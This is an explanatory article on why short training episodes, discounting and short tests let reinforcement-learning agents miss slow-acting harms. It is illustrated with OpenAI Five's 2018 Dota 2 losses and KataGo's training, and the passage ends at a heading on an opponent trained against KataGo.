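# Slow-acting strategies and the limits of short training episodes and short tests for AI agents

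## How training and testing limit how far ahead an agent looks

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go and video games, and since 2022 AI companies have used it at scale to train large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding tools. The program receives its scores within a limited time, and developers' tests before release also last a limited time, but some actions do their damage later. A move in a strategy game may lose the game twenty minutes afterwards, and a hasty change to a piece of software may cause no problems until somebody tries to build on it. Training can fail to correct such faults, and tests can miss them.

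A *slow-acting strategy* is a course of action, by an agent or its opponent, whose decisive effects come long after the steps that cause them. A *slow failure* is harm, or a loss of performance, that builds up over many steps, each of which looks acceptable at the time. Examples have appeared in games, chat models, coding and simulated businesses. Short-sightedness is only one of several mechanisms that can cause them, and a fix for one mechanism often does nothing for another.

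### What an agent learns from

An *agent* is a program that acts on an *environment*. At each step, the agent observes something about the environment and picks an action. The environment changes in response and returns a number, the *reward*, which can be negative. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. In a video game, a step may be a fraction of a second. For a language model, it may be a single token (a word or part of one) or a whole turn, in which the model calls a tool and reads the result. So 500 steps can be a minute of play or a page of text.

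Since the return lies in the future, many training methods also learn a *value estimate*, a prediction of the return that will follow from a given state if the agent keeps following its current policy. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) describe such values as turning a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward or loss. An agent that took 500 actions before a loss has to find out which of them mattered, because the reward signal doesn't identify the actions responsible. Delay and noise also make it hard to tell a good decision from good luck.

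An agent might face a single choice. It can take an action that brings a reward of 1 now and, 500 steps later, a loss of size L, or it can decline and get neither, with everything else the same. If L is greater than 1, the action does more harm than good, and an agent that counted every consequence in full would decline. Whether training produces an agent that declines depends on settings that the designers may have chosen for other reasons.

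### Discounting

The usual definition of the return multiplies each reward by a weight that shrinks with delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward that comes k steps after R₁ has weight γᵏ. If γ is below 1, the sum stays finite even if the interaction never ends. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) suggests that practical algorithms perform worse when γ is above a certain value, so designers often settle for a lower γ than the task seems to call for.

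At γ = 0.99, the loss in the example has weight 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. The action is then worth 1 − 0.0066L, which stays positive until L exceeds about 152. An agent that accepts a loss of 100 for a gain of 1 is therefore correctly maximising its training objective.

Two summary figures help in reading a discount factor. The *half-life* is the delay at which a reward's weight has fallen to one half. Setting γᵏ = ½ and solving for k gives

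half-life = ln 2 / (−ln γ) steps,

which is 69 steps at γ = 0.99. The 500-step delay is a little over seven half-lives. (*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) applies the same definition backwards, to the rate at which past outcomes lose influence.) The *effective horizon* is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) steps,

the form that *POMRL* (2022) uses, and at γ = 0.99 it comes to 100. A reward of 1 at every step for ever is then worth as much as 100 undiscounted rewards of 1.

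The effective horizon is a rough convention, and the weight on rewards declines smoothly past it. At γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen share ε of the total weight. For this kind of discounting, that number is ln ε / ln γ, rounded up. Covering all but 1% at γ = 0.99 takes 459 steps, so the loss in the example falls outside this longer horizon too.

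| γ | Half-life (steps) | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of a loss 500 steps away | Loss needed to outweigh a gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | about 10⁻²³ | about 10²³ |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 0.0066 | 152 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 200 | 0.082 | 12.3 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 0.61 | 1.65 |
| 1 | none | unlimited | 1 | 1 |

Raising γ only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.999, reduces the loss needed to deter the action from 152 to less than 2. Multiplying the effective horizon by the length of a step converts it from steps to time. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a step lasts 0.133 seconds of game time, and a discount factor of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about 180 seconds.

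Raising the discount factor γ does not always make an agent's choice more prudent. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small example in which one option gives a reward of 10 immediately and the other yields 0, then 50, then −50. The second option is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. Below this range the 50 is discounted too heavily, and above it the −50 cancels too much of the 50. An agent with a middling horizon therefore gets a total reward of 0 instead of 10, which is worse than an agent that considers only the next step. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that for every finite effective horizon, some task needs a longer one.

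Language models are usually trained without discounting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1. *ProCredit* (2026), an exception, discounts by the turn and shows that an extra turn that changes nothing still multiplies every later reward by another factor of γ, a "length tax" on long attempts. This discourages unnecessary turns, but it also shrinks any penalty that arrives late, so a designer who adds discounting to keep attempts short also shortens the agent's horizon.

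### Where an episode stops

Training data come in *episodes*, each a complete attempt at a task, from a start state to an end state or a time limit. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used software library for training environments, distinguishes two ways an episode can stop. *Termination* happens when the agent reaches an end state, such as winning, losing or finishing the task. *Truncation* happens when a time limit stops an attempt that could have continued. (The word also covers cutting a training segment short in the middle of an attempt.) No rewards can follow a termination, so the value of what comes next is zero. After a truncation, further rewards were still possible, but the training data don't include them.

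Suppose that training stops every episode at step 200 and treats the stop as a termination. An agent that takes the action at the start receives the reward of 1, but the loss due at step 500 never enters its return. This is true for any γ and any size of loss, so a penalty of a million would deter the agent no more than a penalty of 2.

For some tasks, an agent is right to ignore what would happen after the time limit. Towers and colleagues imagine a race over a fixed number of laps. If the race really ends at the finish line, a car that would crash just after crossing it has lost nothing. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler example called the Last Moment problem. The agent can wait for no reward, or jump into a trap for a reward of 1, followed by a reward of −1 on every later step. With a fixed final step, the best policy is to wait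 and jump at the very end. Ignoring later steps becomes a problem when the limit was used only to reset the environment often and give the agent varied experience in training, and the deployed agent will keep running past it. Pardo and colleagues call it a common mistake to treat such limits as real endings.

Their remedy is *bootstrapping*: using the agent's own value estimate in place of rewards it has not yet observed. With a cut at step 200, the return from the start becomes

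(discounted rewards up to step 200) + γ²⁰⁰ × V(state at step 200),

where V is the value estimate. In the example the loss is still 300 steps away at the cut, so a perfect estimate would be −γ³⁰⁰L, or −0.049L at γ = 0.99. Multiplying by γ²⁰⁰, about 0.134, gives −0.0066L. A perfect estimate thus restores the weight that discounting had left to the loss, and no more. If V is zero, the result is the same as with no bootstrapping at all. If V is ten times too pessimistic, a loss of about 15 is enough to deter the agent. Everything depends on the estimate.

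An accurate estimate requires that the state at step 200 show some trace of the earlier action and that the agent learn from its training data that this trace leads to a loss. Without the trace, the estimate would be the same whether or not the agent had taken the action. If every episode starts afresh and stops at step 200, the training data never contain the loss, so an estimate fitted to them has no basis for predicting it. The agent can still learn about the loss if a batch of training data ends at step 200 but the episode continues in the next batch. *rl-triton* (2026), a paper on software for credit assignment, treats this case separately. The loss then appears in a later batch, and repeated updates carry its effect back to the estimates for earlier states. Starting some episodes from late states can have the same effect.

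Training for language models mostly does not use this machinery. In the standard set-up that Yang and colleagues describe, an episode is a single response, which ends at an end marker or a maximum length, and the model receives one reward when it is over. Most methods compute the return from complete episodes and do not bootstrap. *Hista and Numca* (2026) explicitly treats a response that reaches the maximum length as having reached a terminal state. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) extends the same pattern to agents that work over many turns, with a single reward at the end of the whole interaction, called an *outcome-only reward*.

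With γ = 1 and an outcome-only reward, the weight given to a loss drops abruptly to zero at the end of the episode, instead of fading gradually as in the earlier table. Until then, a loss can count in full if the final score reflects it. A later loss counts only if the person or system scoring the attempt foresees it and lowers the score. The score then serves as a value estimate and has the same weakness, because the agent learns only about the consequences that the scorer predicted.

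### Where a test stops

Tests also have a limit, the *evaluation horizon*, which is the time or number of steps after which a test stops recording consequences. The idea is old in planning theory. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes a finite-horizon problem as one in which the agent is judged over a fixed number of stages.

A 200-step test of the example gives the agent a score of 1 and stops 300 steps before the loss, so repeating the test never reveals the loss. An agent that has learned to decline the bait scores 0 on this test and an agent that takes it scores 1, so developers who pick the higher scorer will pick the more harmful agent.

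The evaluation horizon is independent of the training horizon. An agent trained with γ = 1 on 10,000-step episodes may be tested for only 200 steps, and one trained on single responses may be tested in a year-long trial. Lengthening the test changes what its operators learn, but it doesn't affect the agent unless they act on the result.

### Slow failures, long tasks and slow opponents

Slow failures usually come from repetition, so suppose the agent now takes the action at every step instead of once, and each action causes a loss of 3 after 500 steps. For the first 500 steps, the agent gains 1 per step. After that, each step brings a gain of 1 from the current action and a loss of 3 from an earlier one, a net change of −2. The running total is +200 after 200 steps and +300 after 600, then falls to zero at step 750 and −500 by step 1,000. A test can therefore run longer than the delay and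 still end with a positive total, so testers could miss the problem unless they check whether the total is falling. At γ = 0.99, the agent still values each action at about 0.98 at every step, because the losses now arriving come from earlier choices that it can no longer change.

A task's length is separate from how long its consequences take to appear. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions needed to complete it, and a *long-horizon task* as one that needs many. Checking a thousand invoices is a long task even if each error comes to light immediately, while changing one line of a program may take an agent a few steps and cause trouble months later. Some researchers report a *time horizon* for AI systems, meaning the length of task (in human working time) that a system completes with a given reliability. It also measures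 task length and doesn't measure the delay before consequences appear.

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, make the difference exact by defining the credit assignment length, the smallest number of steps one must count before the best action has earned strictly more than every inferior one. In the single-choice example, without discounting and with L above 1, declining is best, but taking the action stays ahead until the loss arrives, so the length is 501 (the present step and the 500 after it). Ni and colleagues also describe a maze task of up to 1,500 steps that requires memory across its whole length but has a credit assignment length of 1, because the right move has an immediate advantage. Discounting can shorten the credit assignment length by changing which action counts as best. At γ = 0.99 and with a loss of 100, taking the action becomes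 the best choice by the discounted measure, and the length drops from 501 to 1.

With an outcome-only reward, which comes at the last step of an attempt, the credit assignment length is the length of the whole attempt, even if each mistake was obvious as it happened. Denser rewards can help in this case because only the reward is delayed, not the consequences. They cannot help in the same way when the harm itself has yet to occur.

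Whether a test can find the loss also depends on who causes it. If the agent's own actions accumulate harm, the harm will appear in any run that lasts long enough, and a sufficiently long test with the right measurements will find it. If the loss comes from an opponent's slow-acting strategy, it may appear only against certain opponents. Suppose the reward of 1 is a pawn that the opponent has deliberately left undefended, and the agent loses only if the opponent knows how to exploit the capture. Taking the pawn is then correct against most opponents. The agent will pass a test of any length if no opponent in it plays the trap, and it may have behaved sensibly given every opponent it had met.

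### Four causes of a slow failure

These distinctions leave four separate reasons why a slow failure may reach the world outside the laboratory.

| Cause | In the 500-step example | What could change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting shrinks the loss to almost nothing | γ = 0.99 leaves 0.66% of it | A higher γ |
| The episode ends before the loss arrives | Training stops at step 200 and assigns no value to what follows | Longer episodes, or bootstrapping from an accurate value estimate |
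| The test ends before the loss arrives | Testers stop recording at step 200 | A longer test, or a measurement at step 200 that predicts the loss |
| The agent never met such a situation in training | The loss follows only under a condition that training did not include | Training that includes the condition |

A test that ends too early lets an existing fault in the agent go unnoticed, whereas the other causes create the fault. When a failure surprised the developers, therefore, a short test was nearly always present alongside one of the other causes.

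Training may never include the situation in which the loss occurs, and this cause is the easiest to miss when discussing horizons. Suppose the loss occurs only when a certain kind of opponent is present, and no training episode contained one. Every time the agent took the action in training, it gained 1 and lost nothing. Its value estimate is accurate for everything it has experienced but will be badly wrong when it meets such an opponent. Setting γ to 1 or running episodes of a million steps would not help. *Self-play*, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, is especially prone to this gap because the agent meets only the strategies those copies use.

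Causes can also act together, which makes them hard to diagnose by trying one remedy at a time. With γ = 0.99 and 200-step episodes that do not bootstrap, lengthening the episodes to 1,000 steps includes the loss in the data, but with a weight of only 0.0066. If γ is raised to 1 but the 200-step limit stays, the loss has a weight of zero. An experimenter who tried either change alone would see the agent keep taking the action and might wrongly conclude that its horizon was not a cause.

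Even with γ = 1, full-length episodes and ample experience of the loss, an agent may fail to connect the loss with an action 500 steps earlier. This is a failure of credit assignment, since the loss counted in full but the learning method did not use that information. The resulting behavior can look just like the effect of discounting, but a higher γ would not fix it.

Each cause requires different evidence. To check discounting, one can calculate its effect from γ, the length of a step and the delay. To check episode length or test length, one compares it with the delay, and for training one also checks how the software treats the final state. It is much harder to establish whether the agent had met the situation before. That requires either searching the training experience, which developers seldom publish, or running the training again with the situation added and everything else unchanged.

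## OpenAI Five: a Dota 2 team beaten in the long game

In August 2018, a team of five bots called OpenAI Five lost two games of the video game Dota 2 to professionals. The bots fought well, but the humans gradually became stronger than them, and some critics concluded that this kind of training could not produce long-term planning. Discounting was an obvious possible cause, since the AI company OpenAI had trained the bots with a discount factor below 1. OpenAI later published most of its training settings, a list of match results and an experiment with longer horizons, which together allow a rough estimate of how much discounting contributed to the losses.

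### The game and the bots

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete, and a team wins by destroying the *ancient*, the main building in the enemy's base. Towers guard the approaches to it. Each player controls one character, called a *hero*. Heroes earn gold by killing enemies and computer-controlled creatures and by destroying buildings, and they spend it on items that make them stronger. A team can therefore fight early for kills and towers, or avoid fights and collect gold so that it can fight later with better-equipped heroes. A typical game lasts 45 minutes. The bots chose an action 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times per game.

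A copy of the same neural network controlled each hero. The network learned entirely by self-play, with 80% of games against the latest version of itself and 20% against older ones, and it played 180 years of games per day, according to OpenAI (2018). Each hero received a reward of 5 for winning. Because that reward might be 20,000 steps away, OpenAI added smaller ones for events that usually help, such as gaining gold or destroying a tower, and penalties for dying. It also subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, so each hero received −5 for losing. Some decisions followed hand-written rules, or *scripts*, including which items to buy and how to use the *courier*, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.

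### Two defeats in Vancouver

The bots played both games at The International, the annual world championship of Dota 2. On 22 August they met paiN Gaming, a mostly Brazilian team that OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) placed among the top 18 in the world. According to The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018), the bots began to win fights and collect more gold about a third of the way through. The humans caught up by taking towers, although the bots still had more kills. The bots gave the humans time to attack elsewhere by lingering outside the lair of Roshan, a monster whose killers gain an item that revives a dead hero. The bots' towers fell one by one. After about 51 minutes, the humans won a last fight and destroyed the bots' exposed ancient.

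The next day, the bots faced star players from China. They led by nine kills to four early on, and kills and towers were about level at 23 minutes, as The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018) reported. But the humans had chosen a slow-acting strategy, described in The Verge's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence* (2018). One player gathered gold to build up a single hero while the other four kept the bots busy. The bots showed no sign of responding, and by the end that hero helped to overwhelm them. They lost after 45 minutes. Mike Cook, a games researcher who followed the matches, told The Verge that this style is natural for human players, but that for bots it is "extreme long-term planning".

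In both games the bots typically kept pace on kills but rarely on gold, which PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018) considers the better guide to who is winning. The length of a game also seemed to matter, as the results in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggest:

| Date (2018) | Opponent | Bots' results | Length (minutes:seconds) |
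|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Commentators and former professionals | Won, won, lost | 21:38, 24:56, 35:47 |
| 9 August | Team Secret | Won, lost, lost | 17:00, 48:46, 38:55 |
| 22–23 August | paiN Gaming; Chinese stars | Lost, lost | 52:29, 45:44 |
| 5 October | Team Lithium | Won, won, won | 48:57, 48:16, 31:33 |

In August, every win took less than 25 minutes and every loss took more than 35. Part of this contrast arose because the humans surrendered in all three games the bots won, while the bots played their losses to the end. The loss on 5 August is weak evidence about the long game because the audience had deliberately given the bots a bad set of heroes. Before play began, the network estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%, according to OpenAI (2018). The two losses to Team Secret are more informative because they also came late, although the rules differed from those in Vancouver.

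### How far ahead the training looked

The training system worked on several time scales at once, most of them far shorter than a game.

| Setting | Steps | Game time |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 1 | 0.133 seconds |
| Backpropagation through the network's memory | 16 | 2.1 seconds |
| Weighting of later surprises (λ = 0.95) | about 20 | 2.7 seconds |
| Segment of play sent for training | 256 | 34 seconds |
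| Effective horizon of the final discount factor | 6,300 | 14 minutes |
| Typical game | about 20,000 | 45 minutes |

The 16-step limit concerns memory. The network carried information forward from step to step, but training traced errors back through only 16 of those steps. This made it harder to teach the network what to remember, but late rewards still counted. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) points out that the bots learned to play hour-long games despite the limit.

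The next setting belongs to *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), the method that judged whether an action had turned out better or worse than expected. At each step t, GAE compares the value estimate V with what the following step reveals:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward and sₜ is the state. The result, δₜ, is a surprise, positive if things went better than V predicted. The action's score adds up the present surprise and later ones, with shrinking weights:

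Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0.95 and γ close to 1, the weights add up to about 20. By the end of a 256-step segment, the weight on a single step has shrunk to about two millionths, so cutting the sum off there barely changes it.

A mistake at minute 10 that loses the game at minute 40 can therefore change the bots' behaviour only through the value estimate, V, which has to drop within seconds of the mistake. Training can produce this drop gradually, as repeated updates carry the effect of a defeat back through about fifty segments. Missing endings can't be the cause, because training games ran to their end, so the data included the defeats, and the short segments used bootstrapping. The remaining possible causes are the discount factor and errors in V for positions like the one the Chinese players built.

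The bots' discount factor in August is less certain. In June 2018, OpenAI reported that it had raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during its latest training run. The paper dates the start of the run that produced the Vancouver bots to 30 June and gives horizons for it from 60 to 840 seconds, without saying when each applied. Days after the defeats, The Verge reported a "reward half-life" of 14 minutes. Raiman and colleagues give γ as 1 − 1/6300, which has an effective horizon of exactly 14 minutes but a half-life of 9.7 minutes. The Verge was therefore probably reporting the horizon and calling it a half-life, in which case the bots already had their final discount factor when they lost.

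A reward 20 minutes away is 9,000 steps away, and its weight depends heavily on which figure is right:

| Setting | γ | Half-life | Weight after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June 2018 post, start of run | 0.998 | 46 seconds | about 10⁻⁸ |
| OpenAI's June 2018 post, later in run | 0.9997 | 5 minutes | 0.07 |
| Final setting, and probably August 2018 | 0.99984 | 9.7 minutes | 0.24 |
| The Verge's half-life, taken literally | 0.99989 | 14 minutes | 0.37 |

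At the most likely setting, a benefit 20 minutes away had to be about four times as large as an immediate one to count equally. This setting still favoured the present, but far less than γ = 0.998, which would have made the later benefit count for almost nothing.

The smaller rewards strengthened the bias. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of game time, to keep the late game, when heroes are powerful and rewards plentiful, from dominating training. With the reward weights in the paper, destroying an outer tower at minute 10 earned each hero 2.25 × 0.6, or 1.35. Winning instead of losing made a difference of 10, so an action at minute 10 that raised the chance of a win at minute 30 by ten percentage points was worth 0.1 × 10 × 0.24, or 0.24. This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a team on its way to winning also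 collects towers and gold. After the first defeat, OpenAI's engineers lowered the smaller rewards in the hope that the bots would concentrate on winning, Filip Wolski of OpenAI told The Register. The bots lost again the next day, although a day is a very short trial for such a change.

Yet the defeats don't quite match what discounting would predict. The bots received their reward for gold as soon as they collected it, so a short-sighted bot should have prioritised gathering it, but the bots fell behind in gold. Hunting down the hero that the Chinese team was building up would also have brought an immediate reward, since killing a rich hero earns extra gold. The bots could therefore have opposed the plan without sacrificing anything for 20 minutes, but they needed to recognise that it was dangerous.

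### Training with longer horizons

OpenAI tested the effect of the horizon by continuing to train a skilled agent at several longer horizons and, for comparison, at its original horizon of 180 seconds. At 180 seconds, a reward 20 minutes away has a weight of about 0.001. Longer horizons raised the win rate against the starting agent, up to the longest that OpenAI tried (6–12 minutes), but with diminishing returns. The three-minute horizon had evidently limited the bots' play, and the learning method could use rewards many minutes away. However, the opponent in these tests was also trained by self-play, so the gains may not carry over to games against humans who patiently build up one hero.

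Another OpenAI run suggests that the last increases in horizon hardly mattered. In 2019 the company trained a new set of bots, called Rerun, from scratch and raised the horizon from 180 seconds to only 360. That gives a reward 20 minutes away a weight of about 0.04, less than it had under either the later June 2018 setting or the final one. Rerun still won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. OpenAI listed the increase from 360 to 840 seconds (14 minutes) among the changes that turned out to be unimportant. If the Vancouver bots had a horizon anywhere near 14 minutes, it is hard to argue that they lost because it was too short.

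In a smaller experiment, OpenAI removed all rewards except those for winning and losing and set the horizon to one hour. These bots learned much more slowly, but they eventually beat a hand-written opponent consistently. They seemed less effective early in the game than bots trained with the usual rewards, though they had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. The choice of rewards can affect which part of a game an agent learns to play well.

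Raiman and colleagues looked for plans inside the trained network by fitting small additional networks that read its memory and predicted events such as which enemy building a hero would help to destroy. These could detect plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one of the games against the 2019 champions, for example, they predicted an attack on the middle towers 55 seconds before the bots were about to complete it. The predictors could have missed longer plans, because they had a discount horizon of only two minutes and would have given little weight to anything much later. The results are good evidence of planning within a fight or an attack, but they don't show whether the bots had any plan for the next quarter of an hour.

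### What self-play left out

Early in training, the bots favored large group fights and put less effort into gathering resources. If they gained an early advantage, they could win in under 20 minutes. If the enemy avoided fights, the bots fell too far behind to recover and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. The paper's description closely matches the defeats in Vancouver, although it doesn't date this phase.

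Self-play could sustain such a habit. When both teams seek early fights, few games include a side that avoids them and spends half an hour strengthening one hero, so the value estimate is trained on few examples of how dangerous such a position is. In *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, an online discussion of the 5 August matches, the writer gwern raised both this possibility and the one about horizons. The bots might neglect the late game because they couldn't learn about it or because they didn't need to. Either way, humans might win by enduring the first rush to gain an advantage later. Another participant asked whether early aggression might be the best way to play, and gwern conceded that it might.

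Some of the bots' errors suggest that they were in unfamiliar situations. In comments that gwern collected during the paiN match, Cook noted that the bots misused a Refresher Shard, an item that appears only when Roshan dies for the third time, and guessed that they had little experience with it. Cook also saw a bot cast its most important spell with no enemies nearby. PC Gamer described both human teams trapping bots in situations that the bots could not escape. Such mistakes hurt the bots within seconds or minutes, so even an agent that heavily discounts future rewards should have learned to avoid them if it had met them often enough.

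Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, warned against reading too much into odd behaviour. In The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*, he recalled a semi-professional player who kept beating an earlier one-against-one bot and blamed its strange habits for its losses. A week later the bot still had those habits, but the player lost to it and never beat it again. This is a fair objection to judging a bot by how strangely it behaves, but a weaker answer to the slow build-up in the second match, where the damage was visible in the result.

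As training continued, the bots began to concentrate resources in their strongest heroes, and when behind they avoided fights and gathered gold. They had learned something like the strategy that beat them, and from then on they also faced it in self-play. The paper does not attribute the change to a single cause. OpenAI was also lengthening the horizon during the run, so the improvement could have come from that or from the new opposition. Separating the two effects would require one run that adds slow-building opponents while holding γ fixed, and another that raises γ without adding those opponents. The paper does not report such a pair of runs.

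### Couriers, scripts and stronger opponents

The rules had also changed just before the tournament. Until 18 August, each hero in the bots' games had its own invulnerable courier, which brought a constant supply of healing items. The heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat, and the bots built their whole style around this. The new rules gave each team one courier, which the enemy could kill, and the bots had only a few days to adjust. OpenAI said it did not believe the change had caused the losses. Brockman was less definite when he spoke to The Outline. He listed the lost healing advantage among the differences from earlier matches, along with hero line-ups chosen by a third party. But Team Secret had already beaten the bots twice on 9 August, in 39 and 49 minutes, with the old couriers and with heroes that the teams had drafted. The bots could therefore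 lose a long game without either change, though both changes may have made a late defeat more likely.

The scripts could have hurt the bots, especially in a long game. Each hero bought its main items from a fixed list, so the bots couldn't change their purchases to counter an enemy who was becoming too strong. After a certain time, the scripts also stopped buying *consumables*, items that a hero uses up. In Dota 2, these include the items that reveal invisible heroes. If the cut-off applied to them, the bots would have dealt with invisibility less well as a game went on, and no change to γ could have helped. OpenAI had also excluded invisibility from its test matches in June. But PC Gamer saw no such weakness in Vancouver, where the bots reacted to players emerging from invisibility faster than any human could. The paper lists item buying among the decisions that remained scripted to the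 end, so scripts alone cannot explain why the bots lost in 2018 and won in 2019.

The opponents at The International were much better than the team the bots had beaten on 5 August, and Brockman told The Outline that OpenAI had gone in expecting a 30–40% chance of winning. But skill was not the only factor. According to The Register, Brockman wrote on Twitter on 21 August, the day before the paiN match, that several non-professional teams had beaten the bots the previous week and that Team Secret had lost its first game while adjusting to the bots' style. gwern argued that humans could adapt during a match in a way the bots could not. Given time, a team could look for a kind of game that self-play had not prepared the bots for.

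The Verge also reported the match commentators' theory that the bots could not take the risks needed for a comeback because they preferred a narrow but likely win to a large but uncertain one. This explanation is weak. A player who cares only about the chance of winning should take more risks when behind, because playing safe then means losing.

### The world champions and the public Arena

In August, OpenAI concluded that the bots needed more training, bug fixes and the removal of the remaining scripts. On 13 April 2019, the bots beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. OG was no longer the strongest team in the world; Irpan (2019), a commentary on the match, cites a ranking that put it 11th. The win was still a far better result than any the bots had achieved in August.

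OpenAI attributed the turnaround to eight times as much training compute. The bots' experience had grown from about 10,000 years of self-play to about 45,000, and the new version won 99.9% of games against the one from Vancouver. But OpenAI had also doubled the size of the network's memory on 26 August, three days after the second defeat, increasing the whole network from 44 million parameters to 157 million. It later let the network decide when to pay gold to revive a dead hero. The extra training probably explains much of the improvement, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

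The basic learning method stayed the same, which weakens one criticism from 2018. Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had told The Verge that the defeats suggested a need for new systems specifically to manage long-term thinking. OpenAI had also expected to need a method that planned at several levels, but found that a larger scale was enough to beat professionals.

gwern was not sure that the win over OG settled the matter. The bots might have learned to play the long game, or they might have become so strong early on that OG never had a chance to try the stalling tactics of the year before. The October results in the earlier table give a partial answer. Against the professional Team Lithium, the bots won two games of more than 48 minutes, using the same hero line-ups and the same version of Dota 2 as in Vancouver. They could therefore win a long game about six weeks after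 their defeats. Whether they could recover from a large deficit, or stop a patient opponent from building up one hero, is harder to judge from the length of a game.

OpenAI then opened the bots to the public, partly to find out whether anyone could beat them reliably. In the OpenAI Five Arena, from 18 to 21 April 2019, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. The bots won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and lost 42 games to 29 teams. OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins. Without those, the bots won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

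The abandoned games weaken the evidence about the late game more than they affect the win rate. Players often quit when they were losing, and some quit right after an unfavourable choice of heroes. At least 43% of the games therefore stopped before the end, so the Arena tested the bots' opening much more thoroughly than their response to a slow build-up. A team that planned to fall behind early and win late would have had to keep playing through the stage at which many others quit.

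One team won ten games in a row, according to GamesBeat. That leaves 32 wins for the other 28 successful teams, so most of them must have won only once. If humans had an independent 1% chance of winning each completed game, the chance of winning a particular ten in a row would be 1 in 10²⁰, so this team had almost certainly found something that worked repeatedly. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reported that OpenAI had switched off the bots' learning for the event, so they could not adapt to it.

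Split-pushing could produce such a streak. A team using it attacks towers in several parts of the map at once and retreats whenever the enemy gathers for a fight, which denies the bots the group battles they excelled at. Discounting would be a poor explanation for losing to it, because each lost tower brought an immediate penalty and even a whole series of losses would fall well within a 14-minute horizon. A lack of similar opponents in self-play would explain the losses better. OpenAI ended the training run on 22 April, the day after the Arena closed, and its paper describes no attempt to train the bots against the methods that had beaten them.

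## KataGo: a slow trap that discounting does not explain

Discounting, too little practice against patient opponents, or both could explain the Dota 2 defeats. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, helps to separate these explanations. It was trained on games played to the end, with no discount on the result. Yet in 2022 researchers trained an opponent that beats it almost every time, using a trap that can take more than a hundred moves to prepare.

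### What KataGo learns to predict

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate spaces, called *eyes*, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

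KataGo starts from random play and learns by self-play. Its neural network has two main outputs: a *policy*, which suggests promising moves, and a value estimate, which gives the chance of winning. As Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains, the value estimate learns to predict who eventually won the game. If the player to move went on to lose, and the network had put the chance of losing at p, the training penalty is

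penalty = −1.5 ln p.

This formula doesn't include the number of moves left, so a position from move 20 counts as much as one from move 200. If the network gives itself a 99% chance of winning a game it loses, the penalty is 6.9, compared with 1.0 if it predicts a 50% chance. Training therefore penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but only if they occur in the training games.

According to KataGo's documentation of its methods, the network also has three outputs with shorter horizons, which predict how the program will rate the position over roughly the next 6, 16 and 50 turns. They speed up learning and help gauge uncertainty, but the main value output still predicts the final result.

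Cut-off episodes don't hide losses either. Some Go programs resign hopeless self-play games, whereas KataGo plays them out. Once the losing side's estimated chance has stayed below 5% for five turns, KataGo searches less and records fewer positions. At an estimated chance of 1%, it keeps about 28% of them. This thins out the data on games that look one-sided, but the eventual result still reaches the network. (A small share of training positions, from alternative moves that KataGo tries out, use the program's own estimate in place of a result.)

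KataGo also gets unusual help with credit assignment. Another output of the network predicts which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game. Wu argues that with only a win or loss to learn from, the network has to infer which part of the board it misjudged, while the ownership target identifies the area directly. If a large group died unexpectedly in self-play, training would correct the ownership prediction for every point the group had occupied.

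### An opponent trained against one program

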